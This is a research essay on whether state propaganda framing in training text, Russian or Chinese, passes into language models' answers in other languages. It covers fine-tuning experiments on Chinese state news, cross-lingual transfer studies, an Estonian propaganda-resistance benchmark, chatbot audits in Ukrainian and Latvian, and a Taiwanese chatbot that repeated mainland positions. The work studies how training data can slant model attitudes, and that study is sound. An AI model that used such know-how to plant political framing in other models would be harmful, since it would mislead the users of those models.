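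The collection contains pro-Russian framing written in Lithuanian, but it cannot be used to estimate how common propaganda is on the Lithuanian web, because the team chose its sources for their propaganda. The recurring narratives portray Lithuania as a puppet state or a "colony" and justify Russia's actions in Ukraine. A model that repeated these narratives in Lithuanian could have learned them without training on any Russian text. Counting pages from state outlets would miss most of the sites that publish them.

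The team is using the collection to train software that recognises propaganda. Running that software on the Lithuanian part of FineWeb2 would give a first estimate of the share, if people checked a sample of the results. The team looked for similar tools in Latvian, Estonian, Kazakh and Georgian and found none. For Ukrainian, Lapa LLM's *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets* includes a model that scores text for manipulation, along with a higher-quality training set of 16.7 million rows and a lower-quality one of 34.2 million. Scoring both sets would show whether quality filtering increases or reduces manipulative text in Ukrainian training data.

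## Whether training in one language changes answers in another

In the transfer route, framing passes from Russian text into Estonian answers inside the model. To detect this, researchers have to train a model on text in one language and compare its answers in another language before and after the training.

In experiments that train a model in one language and test it in another, political attitudes have carried over fairly easily, while newly taught facts have hardly carried over at all. A framing is partly an attitude and partly a set of facts, so neither result settles whether a framing would carry over.

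### Training a model on Chinese state news

Study 3 by Waight and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. It used Llama 2 13B, the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. The team gave separate copies of the model further training on one of three collections of Chinese text:

- Scripted news, the kind that newspapers print on a central directive.
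- Other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
- General web text from CulturaX, matched by length and without documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

The team trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. It then trained every version and the original model on the same 6,706 instruction-following examples, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. The team asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's. A result of 50% would mean the extra Chinese text had made no difference.

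After only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news or general web text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes. The model trained on other state-controlled news answered no and described the system as a hybrid. The one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the model had not simply become more favourable to governments in general.

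General web text had some effect too, so only the difference between the collections' effects is good evidence for the influence of state scripts. Some of the favourable answers may also have been mistakes. For example, the model trained on general web text generated the claims that China's local elections are fair and that the country has a multi-party electoral system. The multi-party claim could be a garbled version of the official phrase "multiparty cooperation" or just an error.

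### Spillover into other languages

The team also tested the model trained on scripted news by asking it the 144 questions in seven other languages or scripts. Spillover was largest in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, followed by Japanese and Korean. It was smaller in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also became more favourable to China. With 144 questions, the margin of error around 50% is about eight percentage points either way, so a weak effect in any one language would be hard to tell from no effect.

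The result for Traditional Chinese is the least surprising, because it is largely the same written language as Simplified Chinese in different characters. It still matters in practice, as Taiwan's Academia Sinica found in 2023 when its own chatbot gave answers from a mainland perspective. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found the most propaganda in the model's answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, less in Traditional Chinese and almost none in English, so a finished product shows a similar order. However, independent Taiwanese writing or safety rules that differ by language could produce the same order without any spillover between languages.

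The spillover in study 3 shows that transfer can happen, but none of the languages tested is small in the sense that matters here. The judge also scored only favourability, which is one part of framing. The team measured spillover into Japanese, Korean and the other non-English languages only for scripted news. In English, it tested all three collections, and general Chinese text also made answers about China somewhat more favourable. Part of the shift in Japanese may therefore come from Chinese text in general, which would still be transfer between languages but would be weaker evidence of the state's influence.

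### How closely the experiment resembles commercial training

The team did not retrain the whole model. It used a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves each original matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

In study 3, the rank, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, was 32. A typical square matrix in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 rows and columns, or about 26 million weights. B and A together have about 328,000 weights, or 1.25% as many. Such a small update might favour a broad change of attitude over learning many separate details. Lowering the rank to 8 made little difference to the results, including the order of the languages.

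The experiment used a fairly realistic amount of scripted news. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and classed 0.13% of them, or 2.6 billion, as Chinese. The 64,000 examples of scripted news had at most 512 tokens each, for a total of at most 33 million. That is little more than 1% of the Chinese text in Llama 2's original training data, similar to the 1.64% share of matching documents in CulturaX.

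The timing is less realistic, since the model was trained on all the state news at the end, whereas in commercial pretraining it is mixed in with other text. Later text tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), and models also memorise recent text more readily. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and do not use it to estimate the effect in ChatGPT or Claude.

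The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and again found both the shift in Chinese and spillover into other languages. That model is even smaller, with 8 billion weights, so the replication does not show what would happen in a much larger one.

The scripted news had a weaker effect on the Chinese answers when the team translated the post-training instruction examples into Chinese. Commercial developers use far more examples than the team's 6,706, which might weaken the effect further. If most of those examples are in large languages, the effect may weaken less in small languages, though the team did not test that.

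### Shared tokens and shared meanings

Waight and colleagues attribute the order of the languages to the tokens they share with Simplified Chinese. The word for "democracy" is 民主 in both Chinese scripts, and Japanese uses the same two characters at the start of 民主主義. When training on Chinese news changes how the model handles these characters in Chinese, it also changes how the model handles them in Japanese. Korean *minju* and Vietnamese *dân chủ* come from the same Chinese word, but Korean is normally written in its own alphabet and Vietnamese in Latin letters. The weaker effect in Vietnamese suggests that shared writing matters more than shared word history.

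With so few languages, though, the order could have other causes, such as how well Llama 2 writes each one. Korean's place in the order is also hard to explain by shared words. Llama 2 has a small vocabulary and splits characters missing from it into bytes, so some tokens that Korean shares with Chinese may be meaningless fragments.

Waight and colleagues cite an earlier study that supports the general idea. In 2023, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza found that vocabulary overlap between two languages helps predict how consistently a model answers factual questions in both. But languages that share vocabulary usually also share grammar, history and news coverage, so this correlation cannot show that shared vocabulary causes the consistency.

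Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, separated these factors by training models from scratch. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted each one into the training text between 0 and 1,000 times per language. They then fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β(A) · N(A) + β(B) · N(B) + error

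where N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of times the model read a fact in languages A and B. The transfer score is 100 × β(B) / β(A), averaged over both directions. At 100%, reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the language of the question. At 0%, it does not help at all. The models had 360 million weights except where the table gives another size.

| Languages and tokens | Transfer score |
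| --- | --- |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion weights | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% |
| The same, with 20% of each token's vector shared | 8.6% |
| The same, with 50% of each token's vector shared | 82.7% |
| English and Arabic in Latin letters | −0.3% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words replaced by English ones | 12.6% |
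| English and Russian, with Russian words replaced by English ones | 23.3% |

A score of 1.9% means training on a fact 100 times in Russian helps the model answer in English about as much as training on it twice in English. The small negative scores are noise around zero.

The two copies of English had the same grammar and meanings, but each word had a different token in each copy. That difference alone prevented facts learned in one copy from transferring to the other, even in a model with 7 billion weights. When matching tokens shared half of their vectors, most of the knowledge transferred.

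The tokens must also mean the same thing in both languages. Writing Arabic in Latin letters gave it tokens in common with English but produced no transfer. Replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised the score to 12.6%. Most of the gap remained, so tokens cannot fully explain it.

These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the 7-billion-weight model transferred more between English and Arabic than the small one. Leading models have far more weights and probably share more between languages, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

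### What Belarusian and Tibetan could show

Belarusian and Russian meet Gaber and colleagues' condition better than most language pairs because they have thousands of related words written in the same alphabet. The word for "people" is *народ* in both, but many other related words differ by a letter or two. "War" is *война* in Russian and *вайна* in Belarusian, and a tokenizer may split them into different pieces. The two languages may therefore share fewer meaningful tokens than a reader of both would expect.

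Kazakh would make a useful comparison because it is mostly written in Cyrillic, but its vocabulary, apart from loanwords, is unrelated to Russian. If the effect depends on sharing meaningful tokens, training on Russian state news should change Belarusian answers most, and Kazakh answers little more than Estonian ones. If a shared alphabet is enough, the change in Kazakh answers should be closer to the change in Belarusian ones.

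If political framing spreads between languages through shared tokens, training on Chinese state news should have little effect on answers in Tibetan, which has its own script. But an experiment that found no effect would be hard to interpret, because the model might write Tibetan too badly for a change in attitude to show. Serbian avoids this problem because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Researchers could train a model on Russian news, which is in Cyrillic, and ask the same Serbian questions in each alphabet. A larger shift in the Cyrillic answers would suggest that shared tokens contribute to the transfer, provided the model writes Serbian equally well in both alphabets.

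There is already evidence that Russian influences the vocabulary models use in Belarusian. Poritski, Volchek and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the evolution of LLM capabilities for Belarusian with OpenAI Evals*, had models translate Belarusian sentences into Russian and back. They chose sentences for which a perfect translation would return the original wording. In tests between May and July 2025 on a new set of 100 sentences, Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced 88% exactly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79% and GPT-4.1 3%.

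GPT-4.1's versions mostly kept the meaning, so its low score does not mean that it mistranslated 97% of the sentences. But the changed sentences showed Russian influence. Models replaced *квіткі* (tickets) with *білеты*, which resembles the Russian *билеты*. They occasionally changed the grammar too, for example by using a masculine adjective with *дзюба* (beak), which is feminine in Belarusian, while the usual Russian word is masculine.

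The models chose these words just after writing the Russian sentence, so the task encouraged Russian influence. Another test avoids this by asking whether a single word exists in Belarusian. General-purpose models got between 53% and 61% of new examples right, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models accepted *масштабны*, a misspelling of *маштабны* (large-scale) with the extra *с* from its Russian counterpart.

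None of these words is political. A scorer who treats Russian-looking words in a Belarusian answer as a sign of Russian framing could therefore flag an answer that doesn't take Moscow's side and miss one that repeats Moscow's account in flawless Belarusian.

### Facts that stay in English

Developers of local models usually rely on continued pretraining, as several teams have done for Ukrainian. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested how many facts a model retains after this step. They expanded an English model to 572 million weights and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to preserve its earlier knowledge.

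Researchers prepared 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of the subjects from the training data for one version of a model. They tested the model by having it pick the right answer from five plausible ones. If the version trained without those sentences could still say in Persian where Einstein died, it had probably learned this from English.

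| Persian training text | Correct in Persian |
| --- | --- |
| None | 26.0% |
| Full | 46.6% |
| Without sentences containing both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without sentences mentioning the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

The model scored 26.0% without any Persian training, and English knowledge seems to have added at most about six percentage points to that. Persian sentences about the subjects added another 14 points. Deleting unrelated text did not lower the score, so the loss from deleting those sentences came from the missing facts, not from having less text.

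The 40.0% figure shows that deleting each sentence that directly stated a fact left much of the model's knowledge intact, probably because it could piece the fact together from nearby sentences. A model may likewise still learn a false claim if a developer filters propaganda by deleting only the Estonian sentences that state it.

Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned a subject. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, the model did little better in Persian than without Persian training, even on facts it knew in English. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it got 46–51% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian. Figures from Persian culture had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for globally known subjects. If the same holds for Russian, a model is more likely to carry over claims about Putin or the Second World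 War than claims about a minor Estonian politician.

### Opinions that move together

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked 15 models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They excluded nine models whose answers depended too much on the wording. The other six gave similar answers in all five languages, with a few differences on topics such as environmental protection.

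Similar answers do not prove transfer, because a model could have learned the same opinion separately in each language. The team therefore trained two of the models to be more left-wing or more right-wing, using only English text based on party manifestos. It used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. The answers in all five languages shifted by almost the same amount. If the models' opinions were separate in each language, only the English answers should have moved.

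All five languages use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of text online, so the result may not extend to Tibetan or even Belarusian. The training also rewarded the model directly for taking a position, while a model trained on Russian news only learns to predict the next token. Weeber and colleagues mention a broader experiment in which Choenni and colleagues (2024) trained models in Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian and measured changes in cultural values in twelve languages. The training language had only a small effect, and there was no systematic difference between Western and non-Western languages.

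### Why a framing might behave like either

A fact about a little-known company links one name to one detail, and a model asked in another language has to retrieve that link from different tokens. An attitude can instead attach to concepts the model already has in both languages, such as taxes or the Communist Party. The experiments on intermediate layers suggest that models share many concepts across languages, so a small change in how a model treats one of them could affect its answers in every language.

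Differences between the experiments also exaggerate the contrast. Gaber and colleagues taught facts to models that were still learning both languages, while the opinion experiments used models that already knew them. Fact tests require the right answer, whereas study 3 counted a slightly more favourable answer as much as a far more favourable one. A fairer comparison would be to train one model on Russian text containing both new facts and a new attitude, then test for both in Belarusian.

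The Russian state account of Estonia's annexation is sympathetic to Moscow and relies on selected details, such as the parliament's application to join the Soviet Union. If only the sympathy transferred, an answer in Estonian might be milder about Moscow without repeating the Russian account. A test of how favourable answers are to Moscow would detect that change, but it could not show whether the selection of details had transferred too.

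Text in the local language may also limit how much framing carries over from the dominant one. In the Persian experiment, the model learned more from Persian text than from English text, and Estonians have written a great deal about 1940. If so, transfer from Russian should matter most on subjects that Russian text covers heavily and Estonian text hardly mentions, such as Russia's part in the war in Syria.

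## Answers in Ukrainian, Estonian and other languages beside Russian

Training experiments show that attitudes can pass between languages inside a model, but not how often this happens in the chatbots people use. For the languages around Russia, the best evidence comes from audits that compare finished models' answers to the same questions in two or three languages. They mostly find Moscow's framing in the Russian answers and much less of it in the Estonian, Latvian or Ukrainian ones, which suggests that the framing tends to stay in Russian. The audits show little sign of it spreading to other languages in the strongest models, but they don't rule this out in weaker models or in languages such as Belarusian.

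### A benchmark for Estonian

In June 2026 a test called Propaganda Resistance appeared on the Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* ("yardstick for language models"), a public leaderboard of how well models handle Estonian. The institute developed the test with Propastop, a volunteer group that monitors Russian propaganda. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the two organizations identified 14 narratives that Russian influence operations promote. These include claims about Crimea, the war in Ukraine and the annexation of the Baltic states, so the test covers Estonia's annexation in 1940.

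The institute wrote 75 questions in three styles. Neutral questions ask about a topic, biased ones assume that a Russian claim is true, and malicious ones are designed to elicit misinformation. Sixty models answered the questions in Estonian, English and Russian, giving 225 answers per model. The models had no web search or other tools, as The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* notes, so the answers came from their weights. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating the Russian claim.

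The published scores out of 100 appear to be the average mark as a percentage of five. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, got the top mark on 77% of its answers and a middling one on 2%. If the rest got a 4, its score should be

(0.77 × 5 + 0.21 × 4 + 0.02 × 3) / 5 = 0.95,

or 95 out of 100, and the reported score is 94.9. On this scale the worst possible score is 20, not 0.

For leakage, the figure that matters is the gap between a model's Estonian and English scores. News coverage of the benchmark concentrates on the Russian answers, but the overall scores limit how bad the Estonian answers can be. Suppose the overall score S is the plain average of the three languages. Since neither English nor Russian can score above 100,

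Estonian score = 3S − English score − Russian score ≥ 3S − 200.

| Model | Overall score | Lowest possible Estonian score | Equivalent average mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2 | 85.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.9 | 84.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 46 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73 | 20 (no limit) | 1 |

The two Claude models are very unlikely to have repeated Moscow's claims often in Estonian. Their true Estonian scores are probably well above these minimums, because BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report on the benchmark, says the best models' answers differed only slightly between languages.

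The calculation gives little or no information about weaker models. For those, BNN reports differences of up to 15% between languages, and cheaper and open models did markedly worse in Russian. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash all scored lower in Russian than in English. This home-language effect does not show whether their Estonian answers were closer to the Russian or the English ones.

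With 75 answers per language, and marks that vary by about one point from answer to answer, chance alone could produce a gap of around six points out of 100, so a small gap would not establish a real difference between languages.

### What a low Estonian score would mean

Even a large gap between Estonian and English could have causes other than leakage, such as the wording of the questions. BNN reports that the models' weaknesses appeared only when users asked slanted questions or deliberately sought biased content. In some cases such questions nearly doubled the chance of a propaganda-style answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost most of its marks on malicious questions. But a malicious question already contains the Russian framing, so a model that accepts it may be following the user's wording rather than repeating something it learned from Russian text. Neutral questions are much better evidence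 of leakage, and the models seem to have done fairly well on them.

Weak Estonian is another possible cause, but the institute's other tests provide some evidence against it. BNN describes Gemini's results on propaganda as inconsistent despite its ability in Estonian, so poor language skills are an unlikely explanation for that model. Propaganda scores also appear to have improved more than Estonian skills. The best model released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 73.1 on propaganda, which would put it in the bottom third of the models released in 2026. Yet the institute found only small improvements in how models handle Estonian language and culture, and some newer models did worse than their predecessors.

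The models' better Estonian therefore probably doesn't explain their better propaganda scores. I would look first to post-training, in which developers teach models to treat disputed claims carefully, presumably mostly in large languages. That caution may carry over into Estonian, much as training on English party manifestos shifted models' opinions in five languages. If so, transfer between languages can protect answers in a small language from propaganda as well as expose them to it.

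A model can also do badly without showing any gap. Desmarais (2026) reports in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* that all four models from the French company Mistral scored below 40%. If that figure is on the same scale, their average mark was below 2, close to outright repetition. At least 12 of their answers referred to sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik. Web search was switched off, so the models must have picked up those names in training. But RT also publishes in English and French, so a Mistral model could have picked up its framing without training on any Russian text.

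A high score on the benchmark can show that Russian framing is rare in Estonian answers, but not that those answers use Estonian framing instead. An answer that blames Hitler and Stalin for the annexation, as English-language accounts often do, would presumably score well because it does not repeat Moscow's version.

### Who chose the claims and who marked the answers

The Estonian government sponsors the institute, and Ars Technica notes that countries may disagree about whether something is propaganda or an important cultural truth. The article cites Gregory Asmolov of King's College London, who has studied how Russia works with other BRICS countries to make AI models "culturally sensitive" to its views.

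The objection has some merit for certain items. For example, the benchmark treats as false the claim that NATO broke a promise not to expand east after German reunification. No treaty contained such a promise, but historians still argue about what Western officials told Moscow in 1990, and a model that explained the dispute fairly might lose marks. The ultimatum and the troops sent to Estonia in 1940 are much less open to dispute.

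The choice of claims matters less for leakage than for the ranking, because the test used the same claims in all three languages. It still matters somewhat, because most Estonian text presumably supports the institute's view of these events. If that text tilts a model's Estonian answers in Estonia's favour, it would raise the model's Estonian score and could hide some Russian influence.

The other objection is that the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was made by Anthropic, which also made the top-ranked models, and LLM judges may give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. Propastop's disinformation experts validated the judge, which supports its accuracy, but this check was not fully independent because Propastop also helped choose the narratives. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus ranked just behind the Claude models, so the judge evidently gives high scores to other companies'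 models too.

If the judge consistently preferred Claude's style, that would distort the ranking but cancel out in a comparison of a single model's Estonian and English answers. Poor comprehension of Estonian would distort that comparison too. For instance, a judge that missed the difference between *okupatsioon* ("occupation") and *liitumine* ("joining") would score slanted Estonian answers too generously.

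### Seven questions about the war in Ukraine

The main comparison for Ukrainian is the audit that found Yandex's assistant Alice endorsing Kremlin claims in Russian and refusing questions in English. Ihor Samokhodskyi's project Policy Genome ran it with EU funding and published it in January 2026. The project put seven questions, such as whether the Bucha massacre was staged, to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were 86–95% accurate and endorsed no propaganda in any language. Those percentages correspond to 18 to 20 correct answers out of 21, so the best and worst of the four differ by only two answers.

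DeepSeek shows the clearest effect of language. In Russian, it called Ukraine's Euromaidan revolution a "coup" and described the 2022 invasion as a "special military operation". Samokhodskyi found Kremlin terminology in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). In English and Ukrainian, it consistently identified Russia as the aggressor.

That is a home-language effect. If Russian framing had leaked into Ukrainian, one would expect some of it in the Ukrainian answers too, but the sample is too small to rule out leakage. Even if DeepSeek used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Ukrainian answers in the long run, a set of seven answers would contain none about 9% of the time (0.71⁷).

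DeepSeek can also introduce Chinese framing. According to Cook's article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested DeepSeek for its 2026 report and concluded that it hides key information about Estonia's security and adds Chinese propaganda. An audit that checks only for Russian narratives would miss this.

Alice, Yandex's chatbot, comes closest to showing leakage from Russian into another language. Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that, when asked in Ukrainian, Alice mostly refused to answer or gave pro-Kremlin narratives. But Yandex works under Russian censorship, and Alice's behaviour suggests controls beyond the training data. Samokhodskyi made a screen recording of Alice being asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. It wrote a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal a few seconds later.

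Alice's Ukrainian answers could reflect Russian training text, instructions from Yandex or both, and seven questions are not enough to tell which. Samokhodskyi says Alice "knows the truth" and that its makers have programmed it to hide that truth. The recording supports this claim for one question in English but does not explain the Ukrainian answers.

Samokhodskyi also criticises the Western models for false balance. When asked "Who provoked the conflict in Ukraine?", Grok answered that this "depends on one's perspective". Another model suggested that fully understanding the conflict requires acknowledging concerns about NATO expansion. The question's wording encourages such answers because it presupposes that somebody provoked the war.

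The argument about NATO can also come from English text, because the American political scientist John Mearsheimer has been making it in English since 2014. English answers can contain cruder Russian claims too. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* describes an audit that questioned open models about Ukraine only in English, and the most pro-Russian model spread disinformation in nearly a third of its answers. Russian framing in a Ukrainian answer may therefore have come through English.

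The op-ed goes further than the audit can support when it suggests that models trained on Russian text "absorb and reproduce state propaganda". That may well be true, but the audit was not designed to test it. Samokhodskyi writes in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that its aim was to assess accuracy and bias, "not to prove intent or infer causality".

### One document in two languages

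Seven short questions leave little room for framing, which is easier to see in longer answers. Smirnov compared long, detailed analyses that ChatGPT gave in Russian and Ukrainian, but they covered only one civil society statement.

Both answers noted that Volodymyr Zelensky had won 73% of the vote and that the signatories came from organisations active after the 2014 revolution. The Russian answer used the election result against the signatories and called their statement a "manifesto of limited sovereignty" and their role "ideological supervision". The Ukrainian answer called the statement a "declaration of conditions of loyalty" and described the signatories as "watchdogs" who restrain power from below. Smirnov reads the Russian answer as assuming that winning an election gives a president broad authority to govern, and the Ukrainian one as assuming that other institutions may legitimately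 limit that authority.

The model may have learned the Western liberal vocabulary of its Ukrainian answer from Ukrainian text rather than from an English default. Smirnov observes that reform-minded media, Western-aligned outlets and the civil society organisations themselves write much of the Ukrainian text on this subject. The study did not include an English conversation, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

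Smirnov argues that the differences were not random, because they appeared in the word choice, rhetoric and conclusions alike. I don't think this consistency adds much evidence. All these features come from the same two conversations, and a model predicts each new passage partly from what it has already written. If it happens to write "quasi-elite" early, a hostile conclusion becomes more likely.

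The order of the tasks makes this worse. The model had to translate the statement first, so it had its own Russian or Ukrainian version to draw on when it wrote its analysis, and a slight slant in that translation could have influenced everything that followed. Translation can introduce such a slant. Smirnov cites Levit and colleagues (2025), who found that ChatGPT-4 shifted political texts to the left when translating from Hebrew into English and to the right when translating from English into Hebrew.

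Running each conversation twenty times would show whether the contrast is stable, and leaving out the translation would show whether it affects the answers. Testing other documents and models would show whether the result extends beyond this one statement and ChatGPT. Smirnov acknowledges most of these limits, including the single run and the lack of other coders.

Smirnov also considers whether the difference is bias, since the model might just be adapting to the conventions of each language's readers. I find this unconvincing for Russian. Many people in Ukraine, Estonia and Latvia speak it, so a question in Russian is weak evidence of which state's vocabulary its author expects.

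### Election questions in Latvian

The largest of these audits concerns the sources that chatbots cite. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises a study by Jan Fillies, Gundars Bergmanis-Korāts and Päivi Tampere for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Over ten weeks, they put 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 elections to Claude, Gemini, Google AI and OpenAI's search service. The questions covered candidates, voting rules, history, security and minority rights. They collected 18,263 answers, an average of about 28 for each combination of question, language and product.

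| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |

Russian answers cited such sources more often than Latvian ones on 52 of the 54 questions. Latvian answers also did better than English ones, which is more telling for a small language. One might expect the opposite if web search regularly brought Russian state material into Latvian answers. Latvian probably did better because Latvian media cover Latvian elections thoroughly, while an English search finds less local reporting and more from outlets such as Sputnik. The advantage might shrink or disappear on subjects that Latvian journalists seldom write about.

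A parallel study of Sweden's elections analysed 13,476 answers in five languages. Hostile state-linked sources appeared in 20.9% of the Russian answers, 0.1% of the Swedish ones and less than 1% of the Arabic and Somali ones. Somali has far less text online than Russian, so a shortage of text alone did not lead the chatbots to these sources.

Citations are only a rough guide to framing. Claude cited Russia's Central Election Commission when describing Latvia's electoral system, but answers to checkable factual questions were mostly accurate. An answer could also repeat Moscow's account without citing anyone. The risk is greater on contested subjects. When asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, the chatbots cited hostile sources in up to 80% of their answers. Only 5.4% of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

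The results also depend heavily on the product. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, compared with 16.8% for OpenAI's service, although both could search the same web. Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti shortly before the election, perhaps because Anthropic changed its search or filters. These differences come from companies' choices about search rather than from training text.

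The most frequently cited hostile source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. The Pravda network, which may have been built to influence AI, supplied only 1% of the references to hostile sources, far less than bb.lv or openly state-run institutions did.

### Why Belarusian and Kazakh may differ

Journalists and historians in Estonia, Latvia and Ukraine have written a great deal in the local language that contradicts Moscow on the subjects these audits cover. This probably protects AI answers in those languages from Moscow's framing.

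Belarusian lacks much of that protection, since state outlets publish a sizeable part of the Belarusian text online, and the language's closeness to Russian may make it easier for framing to transfer. So I expect more of the Russian government's framing in Belarusian answers about the war than in Estonian ones, though some of it could come from Belarus's own state journalists.

For Kazakh, the risk probably depends more on the subject, because Kazakhstan's government does not simply repeat Russia's position on the war. The government's favourable coverage of itself could produce the home-language effect measured in the 37-country comparison without making Kazakh answers more favourable to Russia. Georgian and Armenian, like Tibetan, have their own alphabets, which may protect them somewhat from transfer but not from translated Russian articles.

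The team at Vilnius University plans to study the grammar, vocabulary and style that give propaganda in Lithuanian its emotional force. The team's detection software could also score chatbots' Lithuanian answers for slogans and loaded epithets that fact-checking would miss.

Political framing is harder to trace in Tatar than in any of these languages, because most Tatar speakers live in Russia and publishers there must follow Russian law. If a Tatar answer calls the invasion a "special military operation", the model might have learned the phrase from Russian-language text, but it could just as easily have learned it from the Tatar press.

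## Answers in languages beside Chinese and Urdu

Taiwan and mainland China share largely the same written language, though Taiwan uses Traditional characters and the mainland uses Simplified ones. Their text is therefore much more alike than Estonian and Russian are. The mainland produces most of the Chinese text online, and its government claims Taiwan as its territory. Taiwan is also the best-documented case of a neighbour's text changing a chatbot's answers.

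### A Taiwanese chatbot that named Xi Jinping as leader

In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a public test version of the chatbot CKIP-Llama-2-7b online. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that the project aimed to improve how Meta's Llama 2 handles Traditional Chinese, for example in writing about the Ming and Qing dynasties. When users asked about the present instead, the chatbot gave the date of National Day as 1 October, the mainland's date, rather than 10 October, Taiwan's. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) adds that it named Xi Jinping as the national leader, gave the mainland's anthem and described its own nationality as Chinese. Academia Sinica took it offline on 9 October.

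The academy's president, James Liao, said that the researcher had converted training data from Simplified to Traditional characters. A Taipei Times (2023) editorial reports that the researcher did this to save time. Such a conversion changes the characters but not the words. If a mainland text contains "Our country's National Day is 1 October" (an invented example), the converted sentence is correctly written in Traditional characters but false in Taipei. The sociologist Liu Yu-cheng told Chen (陳, 2023), in *AI的價值觀* ("AI's values"), that mainland vocabulary and turns of phrase survive the conversion.

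Which data caused the problem is less clear. Academia Sinica listed data from Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, abstracts of Taiwanese theses, and COIG, an open collection of Chinese instruction-following examples. The chatbot was also partly based on Atom-7b, a version of Llama 2 that the Chinese Llama Community had further pretrained on a large amount of Chinese text. Lee Yuh-jye of Academia Sinica told the Taipei Times (2023) that web content from China had caused the problem and had reached the chatbot through Llama 2. Llama 2's own training text contained very little Chinese, so if Lee is right about the web content, it more likely came through Atom-7b.

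The chatbot's description of its origins suggests that the instruction data also influenced its answers. It claimed that a Fudan University laboratory and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had developed it, which reads like another chatbot's stock introduction copied into a set of example dialogues. *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (2023) explains that COIG also contains examples of country-specific values. But Global Voices names the converted part as "COIG-CP", presumably COIG-PC, which *COIG-CQIA* (2024) describes as a collection of language tasks such as classification and summarisation. Those tasks are a less obvious source of patriotic answers than the values examples.

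The wording of the questions also matters. Global Voices quotes one as "Who is our country's leader?", and for a user in Shanghai, "Xi Jinping" is the right answer. The chatbot may have learned who governed Taiwan but still taken "our country" to mean the People's Republic. An assumption about who "we" are is a basic kind of framing, and a scorer looking for slogans would miss it.

This is closer to proof of leakage than most audit results because the makers know they trained the chatbot on converted mainland text. But the explanation still relies on their account rather than a comparison with a version trained without that text, and the researcher in charge attributed the answers to "hallucinations".

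The incident is a poor guide to training on the whole web, because converting mainland text to Traditional characters removed a cue that the web usually keeps. Most mainland text online stays in Simplified characters, so a model can learn to associate the two scripts with different accounts of Taiwan.

### Ten questions in Chinese and English

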